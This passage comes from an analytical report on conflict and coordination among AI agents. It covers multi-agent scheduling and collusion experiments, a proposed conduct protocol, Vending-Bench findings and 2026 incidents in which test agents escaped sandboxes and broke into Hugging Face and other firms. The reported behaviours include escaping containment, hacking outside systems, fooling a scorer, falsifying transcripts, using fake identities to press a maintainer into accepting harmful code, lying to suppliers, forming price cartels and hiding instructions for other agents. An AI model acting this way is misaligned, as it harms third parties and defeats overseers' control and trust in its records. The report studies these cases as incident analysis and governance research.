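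Those agents were far simpler than today's. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent models from two developers could arrange a half-hour staff meeting. A professor's agent had to find a time that suited up to seven teaching assistants, whose agents could each see only their own user's calendar. In some groups every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while in others the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest on GPT-5.4. The researchers ran each version ten times.

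When the professor's agent held a separate conversation with each assistant and couldn't use information from one in another, the mixed groups with three or more assistants never arranged the meeting, while the all-GPT groups did in 20–50% of runs. When the agent could see all its conversations together, the mixed group with seven assistants succeeded in 90% of runs. So the failure had more to do with memory than with rival developers or ideas of fairness.

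The models did have different habits, though. Opus was more likely to begin by asking everyone for their availability, while GPT-5.4 was more likely to propose a time. GPT-5.4 agents also had trouble ending conversations. A student's agent and the professor's agent exchanged more than a hundred messages about a single meeting because they kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements after booking it.

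Chugh and colleagues conclude that agents need shared conventions about who should speak and when, and about what counts as a valid reply. For instance, an agent that receives a proposal might have to accept it or make a counter-proposal. The researchers doubt that training alone can supply these conventions, since groups of agents on the open web will mix models and software that different people have set up.

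### Two agents and one repository

Suppose a ferry company and a ticket seller maintain a booking program together. The ferry company's agent has orders to remove an old payment method by Friday. The ticket seller's agent, which runs on another developer's model, has orders to add that method to the mobile app by Friday. Both orders are legitimate, and both agents have permission to change the code. On Tuesday night, the ferry company's agent finds that someone has restored the files it deleted.

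In Anthropic's turf war, agents began to suspect sabotage at roughly this point. A minimal conduct protocol would give them six things to do instead, almost all of which would put some strain on an agent's loyalty to its user.

1. Declare. The ferry company's agent leaves a signed note saying whose agent it is, which files it is changing and what result it needs. The ticket seller's agent replies in the same form, and the conflict becomes obvious. But the note also tells a business partner that the ferry company is dropping a payment method, perhaps before it has told its customers. The protocol can limit the damage by never asking for the reason behind an order, although the order itself may reveal a good deal.

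2. Do not interfere. Neither agent may undo the other's work, lock it out or disguise its own programs. This could cost a user the deadline if the other side's version goes live first. There also has to be a way to deal with real danger. If the ticket seller's agent has accidentally exposed customers' card numbers, the ferry company's agent should alert whoever runs the repository and ask that person to block the change.

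3. Do not inject instructions. An agent may openly ask the other to wait. It may not hide an order to delete files in a comment that the other agent will read. Obeying this rule has a price, since hidden commands won the most for their user in the MIT bargaining competition. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to disregard such commands, which reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because models don't always behave as their developers intend.

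4. Pause. Both agents stop changing the disputed files and get on with other work. Here loyalty pulls hardest, because the payoffs resemble those of the restaurant game. If one agent pauses and the other doesn't, the second agent's version becomes the one that customers use. The repository can solve this by freezing the files for everybody, so that neither agent has to trust the other.

5. Refer to the humans. Each agent sends its own user the same short description of the conflict, and an engineer from each company settles it on Wednesday morning. The users may have bought agents precisely so that nobody would bother them with such things. One of them may simply reply "carry on". The agent then has to refuse to break the pause, and it will do so only if its developer has ranked this rule above the user's instructions.

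6. Keep a record. Both agents save the notes, the changes and the times, and exchange a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. An agent that thinks only of its user has a reason to leave out anything that could later count against that user. With the fingerprints, each company can keep its record private until there is a dispute, but can't quietly rewrite it.

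The pause needs a time limit, and someone has to choose what happens when it expires. Chugh and colleagues planted an agent in the staff meeting that always replied promptly and always had an excuse. The meeting often slipped beyond the week because nobody had specified who could go ahead without the difficult participant. A fixed default would give one side a reason to stall. If the old code stands until the two sides agree, the ticket seller's agent can keep the payment method by delaying, and if deletion is the default, the ferry company's agent can get it removed the same way. It is safer to let a named person decide at a set hour.

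An advantage of this protocol is that the agents don't need to share an idea of fairness, because they don't decide who wins. However, each conflict causes a night's delay and needs the attention of two people. This seems reasonable for one conflict, but it could become unworkable if a company's agents had a thousand a day. The developers would then want agents to settle small cases themselves, perhaps by tossing a coin, and would have to agree on what counted as small.

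### A written ban compared with a fine

Researchers on software agents call it regimentation when a rule can't be broken, for example because the repository freezes the files. They call it enforcement when someone has to watch for breaches and punish them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether enforcement works better than a ban that agents merely read.

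Two agents each ran a firm that could make the same two products. Each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. In an earlier experiment that the study builds on, the price was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the two firms' combined output. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms could collude by dividing the market, so that each mostly made one product. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits.

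The researchers tested six pairings of models. Three used the same model for both firms (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired models from different developers. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rule. In the second, each agent's instructions included a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market. In the third, a program checked the public sales figures every round and could punish a firm, first with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and finally with suspension. A firm could return to good standing by behaving better.

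The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They based the score on how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product's sales, compared with what two firms acting independently would do.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
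| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average. It seemed to help with two copies of Grok, whose average collusion score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Monitoring and fines reduced the score in all six pairings, and the mixed pairs responded about as well as the others. The threat alone was not enough, and the program took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

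Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition. If *p* is the chance that a breach leads to a punishment, *S* is the cost of the punishment and *G* is the gain from colluding, then enforcement deters collusion when

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*.

Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit from 80 to 100 per round, a gain of 20. A fine of 35% takes 35 of the 100, so it deters the firm only if the program punishes at least 57% of the breaches. With a fine of 75%, the program needs to punish only 27%. A written ban with no punishment gives an agent that cares only about profit no reason to obey it.

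The drop in severe collusion probably overstates what customers gained. The researchers calculated the score from specialisation and dominance, the same two things the program looked for. Two firms that stayed just below the program's limits would have scored well even if their prices remained high. Total profit fell by only 16%, and fines presumably account for some of that. The researchers accept that agents might learn to game fixed limits like these. They also tested only two firms at a time, using fairly cheap models from 2025.

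Documents such as Anthropic's constitution may still work even though the written ban had little effect, because the ban was a passage in the agents' instructions, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on their rules. Instructions alone can also work when following them does the user little harm, as with the cooperative agents in Anthropic's book exchange. Plausibly, a written request changes what agents do until it interferes with their main goal, which would explain both results.

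Enforcement also requires someone who can detect breaches and collect the penalties. In the experiment, a single program could do this for both firms, much as the owner of a marketplace or repository can, but the open web has no such owner.

### Training agents not to be exploited

Where nobody can impose a fine, a developer has to rely on the agent's own dispositions. Anthropic tried to shape these in Claude Opus 4.7 with a training component on business skills and on standing up to adversarial agents. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company found that this component had contributed to misbehaviour and left it out of the next model, Opus 4.8.

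In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. A version called Vending-Bench Arena makes several agents compete. Opus 4.7 invented rival suppliers' quotes in Vending-Bench to get better prices, and refused every refund. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding no case of Opus 4.8 deceiving others or seeking power as earlier Claude models had. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often.

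With this improvement came lower earnings, and Opus 4.8 made much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's own safety report, also says the model got somewhat worse at handling prompt injection and adversarial situations, and gives the missing training as the likely cause. A developer that makes its agents gentler may also make them easier to cheat.

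The training component is unlikely to explain all of the misconduct. Andon Labs had also seen deception from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and it came back in later models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor and planned to make a rival business dependent on it for stock. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

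Opus 5 then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts are hard to compare because a model that agrees to more truces has more to break. Opus 5's conduct on pricing is more revealing. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed minimum prices and a division of products anyway, seemingly because its orders to make money mattered more.

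Profit doesn't always require lying. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the competitive version while quoting real prices to suppliers and paying refunds, although it also took part in cartels. So it should be possible to train an agent that is honest and still hard to exploit. Anthropic asks for roughly this in its constitution, which says Claude should be courteous by default and suspicious only with reason. The swings in behavior from one Claude model to the next suggest that Anthropic can't yet produce this combination reliably, so a rival that agreed to a conduct protocol couldn't be sure each new release would follow it.

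### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States face the same uncertainty about one another's agents, usually with more at stake. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The proposal extends earlier work on agents that refuse to break domestic law.

Suppose two states agree that their agents won't break into each other's power grids. An intelligence officer later orders an agent to plant a program in the other side's control system. The agent sees that this would break the treaty and refuses. The promise no longer depends on every officer's restraint during a crisis. In the restaurant game, this means both governments have removed "break the rule" from their agents' options, so each government gets 3.

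*Treaty-Following AI* also covers what happens when a treaty's text is unclear. Agents could apply the Vienna Convention's general rules for interpreting treaties, or the treaty could set up its own tribunal. The proposal would hold a state legally responsible for what its agents do, without making the agents legal persons. The hurdles it lists include loopholes. For example, an agent under orders to get results might decide that mapping a power grid doesn't count as breaking into it. The paper also lists the need for monitoring so intrusive that it might reveal secrets. It remains to be shown whether agents can interpret treaties dependably.

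A more basic objection is that a government can't easily know which agents its rival is running. The rival could show inspectors an agent that follows the treaty and run an unrestricted copy in another building. A second copy of a program can be hidden, unlike a second navy. The first item on Shugart's list of things outsiders can't readily check about uncrewed craft is what controls them. The proposal also leaves out agents that private companies deploy, so a government could give the forbidden job to a contractor.

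Treaty-following agents would therefore be most useful to governments that intend to comply but worry that their own officers might not, or that their software might find a loophole without being asked to. These agents would prevent some accidents and unauthorised attacks. To deter a government that intends to cheat, the other side must still be able to detect violations and punish them.

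## Reporting and reviewing incidents between rivals

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and for nine days neither company knew whose agents they were. Other developers then searched their own records and found break-ins that were months old. The companies had agreed on very little beforehand, so each currently decides after such a discovery whether and how to warn its rivals and review the incident with them.

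### Nine days in July

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and ran them in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, because they expected to find material there that would help with the test.

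Hugging Face noticed the intruders and removed them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model the system used. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to a misbehaving test inside their own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared notes and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI named its models publicly on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days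 to tell Hugging Face* rounds up the delay, which was nine days from the start of the break-in according to OpenAI's dates.

Signed requests would not have shortened the delay, because an agent that is breaking in has no reason to sign its requests. The companies identified the agents from traces, and each company held only some of the traces. If Hugging Face had already seen the server name by 16 July, a call to the right person at OpenAI might have identified the agents four days sooner. That person would also have needed the authority to search OpenAI's test records the same day.

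OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving notes for one another. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the same kind of test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff shut that system down, but the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

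OpenAI did warn JFrog quickly, telling the company on 6 July about the flaw the agents had used to take over its software. Security teams have an established routine for reporting a bug to the company that can fix it, but OpenAI had no similar routine for asking whether its agents had reached anyone outside.

### The defenders' AI

Hugging Face also used AI. A language model that sorts its security alerts helped flag the break-in, and analysis agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

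Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, but Tom's Hardware identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model.

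An American company used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by an American laboratory's agents, after another American laboratory's models had refused to help. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders. A developer could offer such access before an incident by approving the security teams of companies that its agents might reach. It wouldn't need a rival's consent, and the victim wouldn't have to search for a model that would help during an attack.

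### The other cases of 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. The tests involved Irregular, an Israeli security company, and were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. At the end of July, Irregular told Google about similar break-ins by Google's Gemini model, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

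The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project on GitHub to accept harmful code, but a human reviewer refused it.

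The table measures each delay from the first known act against the affected party.

| Whose agents | Who was affected | First act | When they were told | Who told them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI | 9 days |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | April, for the earliest | 27 July, for the two it could reach | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months, for the earliest |
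| Google | Three companies | May | Not given | Google, by its own account | Probably 2 months or more |
| Meta | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| AISI | GitHub and some of its users | 25 July | GitHub by 4 August | AISI | 10 days at most, for GitHub |

The Meta row is empty because ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions the case only briefly. Meta said its model had not escaped a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack. The list also omits a fourth incident that Anthropic has since reported, and the four accounts on other services that OpenAI's agents used during the July attack.

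Most of the delay came before anyone at the responsible company knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection. Anthropic found the incidents on a Friday and told the organisations it could reach the following Monday. Neither of those organisations had noticed anything. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would therefore have changed little. It would also have to require companies to check test records regularly, since Anthropic could have found its April incident in April.

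Google waited longest to go public, confirming the break-ins on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. It said disclosure had been unnecessary because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google also said it had made sure the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it notified authorities. These notifications may have been enough for those companies, but other developers learned nothing from them. One public announcement by OpenAI had led to the discovery of six other break-ins within about ten days.

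The party responsible for giving notice also varied. Anthropic had trained the model behind 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, but AISI had deployed it, so AISI told GitHub. In Google's case, the testing company told the developer, which then dealt with the victims. This works as long as each organisation knows when it is responsible for giving notice. Otherwise, a developer and a tester could each assume that the other has done it.

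### Reviews on the developer's terms

After 21 July, people outside OpenAI depended largely on what it chose to release. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure for a fuller account within days. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions while the investigation continued. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. The full reports came out on 26 August.

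The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), comes from two people at METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and one at Redwood, which studies how to control them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but the report found that about 1,200 of them had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after recognising that it lay outside their task.

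The reviewers also revised OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behavior. In July, OpenAI (2026) had described the models as trying to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Guarding the answers better would be a natural remedy under OpenAI's explanation, but developers also need to check that every task can be done if impossible tasks pushed the agents into attacking the scorer.

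OpenAI set the limits of this review. The three researchers spent six days on its premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, so long that the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the reviewers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

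Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a review could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. That agency can investigate an air crash without an airline's invitation.

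The reviewers found far more than OpenAI's first announcement had contained, so a limited review was much better than none. In a naval review, however, both sides meet and present their own evidence. Neither the Hugging Face account nor the METR review was a joint review with equal access to the records. Hugging Face had OpenAI's help with its own technical account, and METR's reviewers answered questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

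Those records may also be unreliable. Agents in the July attack tried to falsify their own transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agent that tried to get harmful code accepted on GitHub edited its earlier posts after someone challenged it. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the cases, suggests keeping logs that agents cannot change. It also notes that AISI had only a summary of the model's reasoning, supplied by the developer. AISI could warn GitHub without the full record, but an investigator would want to see it.

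Even honest investigators can blame the wrong party at first. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July. It now said that the makers of the test OpenAI was running had played no part in OpenAI's use of it, and that an unknown third party had set up an outside server the agents used. An agreed review would leave time for such corrections before anyone decided on a penalty.

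### Channels between companies

The most detailed proposal for a shared system is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The draft came out on 4 August 2026 as a request for comments, according to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). At that stage, no company had duties under it.

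Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a proposal that would require members to report any AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. Members would also have to report some near misses. They could include developers, deployers, cloud companies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, with governments as observers.

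The deadlines would run as follows:

- The organisation that the agent reached hears as soon as possible.
- Customers hear within 72 hours if there is a credible risk that their data has leaked, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- SAFE receives a confidential report within four business days.
- The public gets a preliminary report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- An update on repairs follows within 90 days.

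Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and neither does a model's belief that it is in a simulation. The draft would therefore cover the Anthropic and Google cases, in which the models at first mistook real companies for part of an exercise. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July, so a 30-day deadline would have expired around the end of August. Google disclosed them publicly about three weeks after that. The words "where appropriate" might still have allowed it to argue that it did not have to report publicly.

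Members would also have to preserve the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. Without those records, investigators often can't tell why an agent acted as it did.

SAFE deals with security, so it would miss much of what a conduct protocol should cover. The three agents in Anthropic's turf war all had permission to use the server they locked one another out of. An assistant that reserves twenty hotel rooms and cancels seventeen doesn't breach security either. Rival developers would need to add such cases to the list or report them elsewhere.

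The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety, is older and narrower. In a brief on incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing, an ongoing and often voluntary exchange of safety knowledge, from incident reporting. Its slides for a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. A developer could do both without telling a small company that an agent had been in its systems. The Forum is best placed to spread lessons among developers, but most of the victims in the table were in other lines of business.

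The laboratories have considered borrowing from arms control before. In 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California published the proceedings of a workshop, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. Participants from laboratories, universities and government listed measures that could lower the risk of conflict over AI, including crisis hotlines, joint exercises and incident sharing, for which OpenAI itself needed a channel three years later.

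### Why pilots report their own mistakes

SAFE is modelled on a reporting scheme in aviation. An American pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send a confidential report to NASA, even if no accident followed. NASA removes anything that could identify the pilot and adds the report to a database, where analysts look for patterns such as a confusing chart or a badly placed switch. NASA runs the scheme instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences.

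TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter article, attributes the scheme's success to this independent keeper, the removal of names and a waiver of penalties. Under the aviation authority's rules, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a regulation and reports it within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because somebody else may have seen the mistake, pilots have a selfish reason to report it as well as a public-spirited one. The article adds that the scheme has never exposed a reporter's identity.

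A simple comparison shows what the waiver does. Let *R* be what a company loses by reporting an incident, *F* what it loses if others discover that it kept quiet, and *p* the chance that they will. If it considers only these costs, it reports when

*R* ≤ *p* × *F*.

If a company loses 10 by reporting an incident and 40 if it is exposed, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is at least 25%. If a waiver cuts the loss from reporting to 2, a 5% chance is enough. Anthropic reported its incidents although the victims it reached had noticed nothing, which suggests that a company's reputation or principles can also matter a lot. Anthropic may also have expected other incidents to come out after OpenAI's announcement.

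SAFE has no such waiver. According to the TinyFish article, the draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights, so a victim's lawyer could ask for the records a member had preserved for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been very little pushback, but this was before any member had handed over a damaging file. Waiving penalties for near misses that the developer reports promptly would probably lead to more reports. A waiver that also took away a victim's claim for damages would be hard to defend, since the victim never agreed to the test.

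The anonymity of aviation incident reports is also hard to copy. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so a report without a name could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a report about a swarm of agents that escaped from a hacking test would point to one of those companies even without a name.

Reports from individual employees might work better than reports from companies. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's research runs used exposed Hugging Face accounts, and at about the same time a team inside OpenAI noticed that agents were on the internet without permission. This resembled a near miss, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the importance of the agents' message board. A confidential reporting scheme outside the company might have given the team another way to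 raise the problem, although someone would still have had to read the report and call OpenAI within six weeks.

### A line between governments

Hugging Face and OpenAI could work out between themselves who was responsible for the attack. Schneier (2026) concludes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that a Chinese company's model doing the same thing would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July. If American officials had suspected a foreign state, they could have spent four days considering a response to a test that had gone wrong in their own country.

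American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By both governments' accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The meeting produced no joint statement and did not lead to regular talks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement ruled out one dangerous use of AI, but it gave neither side a way to ask the other about an incident.

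In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. An agreed date is weak evidence that the channel works, and the channel is better regarded as a promise until both sides confirm that they have met, named their contacts and tested it.

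The channel needs a threshold for what each side must report. If each side had to report only serious damage, Google's break-ins would not count, at least by Google's account. If each side had to report every unauthorised action by an agent, officials could receive so many messages that they miss the urgent one. A better test might be whether the other side could mistake the incident for a deliberate attack by a government. The agents in the July attack were only trying to pass an exam, but the attack would have met that test if the victim had been in China.

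Staffing is difficult because companies own most of the agents, whereas naval attachés could ask their own fleet, which had a commander and a log for every ship. An American official who received a question from Beijing on 17 July could not have answered it, since OpenAI itself didn't yet know. Each government would need people on duty who understand the technical evidence and can get an answer from every major developer within hours.

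Some answers would also be more useful than others. A government that admits the agents are its own and says it has stopped them gives its rival useful information, though the admission does it some harm. A denial is much less informative, because a government whose spies had launched the agents would deny it too. The line could therefore clear up accidents that the responsible side is willing to admit, but it would do little to expose an attack that a government wanted to hide.

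Follow-up may be the hardest part to sustain. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting when relations were bad, but CNAS doubts that Beijing would. If the channel closed whenever relations worsened, the governments would lack it when a mistake is most likely to look deliberate. The governments could reduce this risk by fixing the dates of technical meetings in advance and keeping them separate from summits and trade talks.

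### Which naval duties exist today

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each told at least some of the affected parties within about a week of discovering their incidents, though they did so in different ways and without a shared deadline. Google's dates are too vague to show whether it was as prompt. The law may not require notice when developers don't give it voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the July breach, which OpenAI never released.

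Named contacts exist only in a weak form, such as the email address Hugging Face publishes for security problems. That address is useful for reporting a stolen password, but less so for asking a rival at midnight whether an agent belongs to it. None of the companies' accounts mentions a person at another developer assigned to answer that question. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the right people once they had matching evidence, and both were willing to talk. Two hostile companies, or a company and a foreign military, could not count on the same cooperation.

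Regular joint review is the duty most clearly missing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for developers to log their agents' misbehaviour and let independent researchers examine the worst cases. That would improve the evidence, but each developer would still deal with its own reviewer. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had at least eight known cases between them, as many as the two navies took to their 1980 review. The companies had no yearly meeting to review these cases together.

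## How voluntary codes have worked in other industries

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could start a yearly review of their agents' incidents without waiting for a law. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and web crawler operators have all had voluntary codes, which are rules that members follow without being legally required to. The results range from a probable success to a code whose members polluted more than comparable companies that hadn't joined. Much of the difference seems to depend on who can see a breach, whom it hurts and who can punish it.

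### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who didn't live near a plant made no distinction between companies. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

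The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was lenient partly because competition law often limits how far rivals may punish one another.

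American factories above a certain size have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. To account for differences in toxicity, they divided each release by the amount that triggers an emergency report under federal law. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below what they estimated was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

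Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, started out dirtier than nonmembers and improved more slowly. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The study is therefore better evidence that the code did no good than that it did harm.

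The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Companies outside the code made cuts faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

### Why a dirty company would join

Suppose membership brings a company goodwill worth 5 and costs 1 in dues. The work that the code requires costs 2 for a clean company, which has done most of it already, and 6 for a dirty one. With these illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

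| | Joins and does the work | Joins in name only | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean company** | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Dirty company** | −2 | 4 | 0 |

If outsiders can't tell which members follow a voluntary code, clean and polluting companies alike do best by joining in name only, a problem economists call moral hazard. A code without checks also attracts polluting companies that wouldn't join if they had to do the work, which is adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation while others do the work of improving it.

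Membership also helps a dirty company if a neighbour sues after a spill, because the company's lawyers can cite it as evidence that the company followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call the code a possible "smoke screen" because it makes companies look alike when they would otherwise have responded to public pressure in visibly different ways.

In the table, a penalty of more than 2, if it were sure to be imposed, would make the clean company do the work, and one of more than 4 would keep the dirty company out. Without penalties, the goodwill should shrink as the public learns how little membership means, and honest members should leave. King and Lenox found no sign of this by 1996. A few large companies, such as DuPont, may gain enough from a better industry reputation to support the code even if others shirked. Bigger companies did join more often, as did better-known ones, judged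 by whether business students recognised their names.

### More pollution, fewer accidents

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary code, so it is hard to compare members with outsiders. A company might join because it expects trouble cleaning up, and its slow progress would then be weak evidence about the code's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the code too. But that pressure wouldn't directly change what the Louisiana plant released. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it much cheaper to clean up another.

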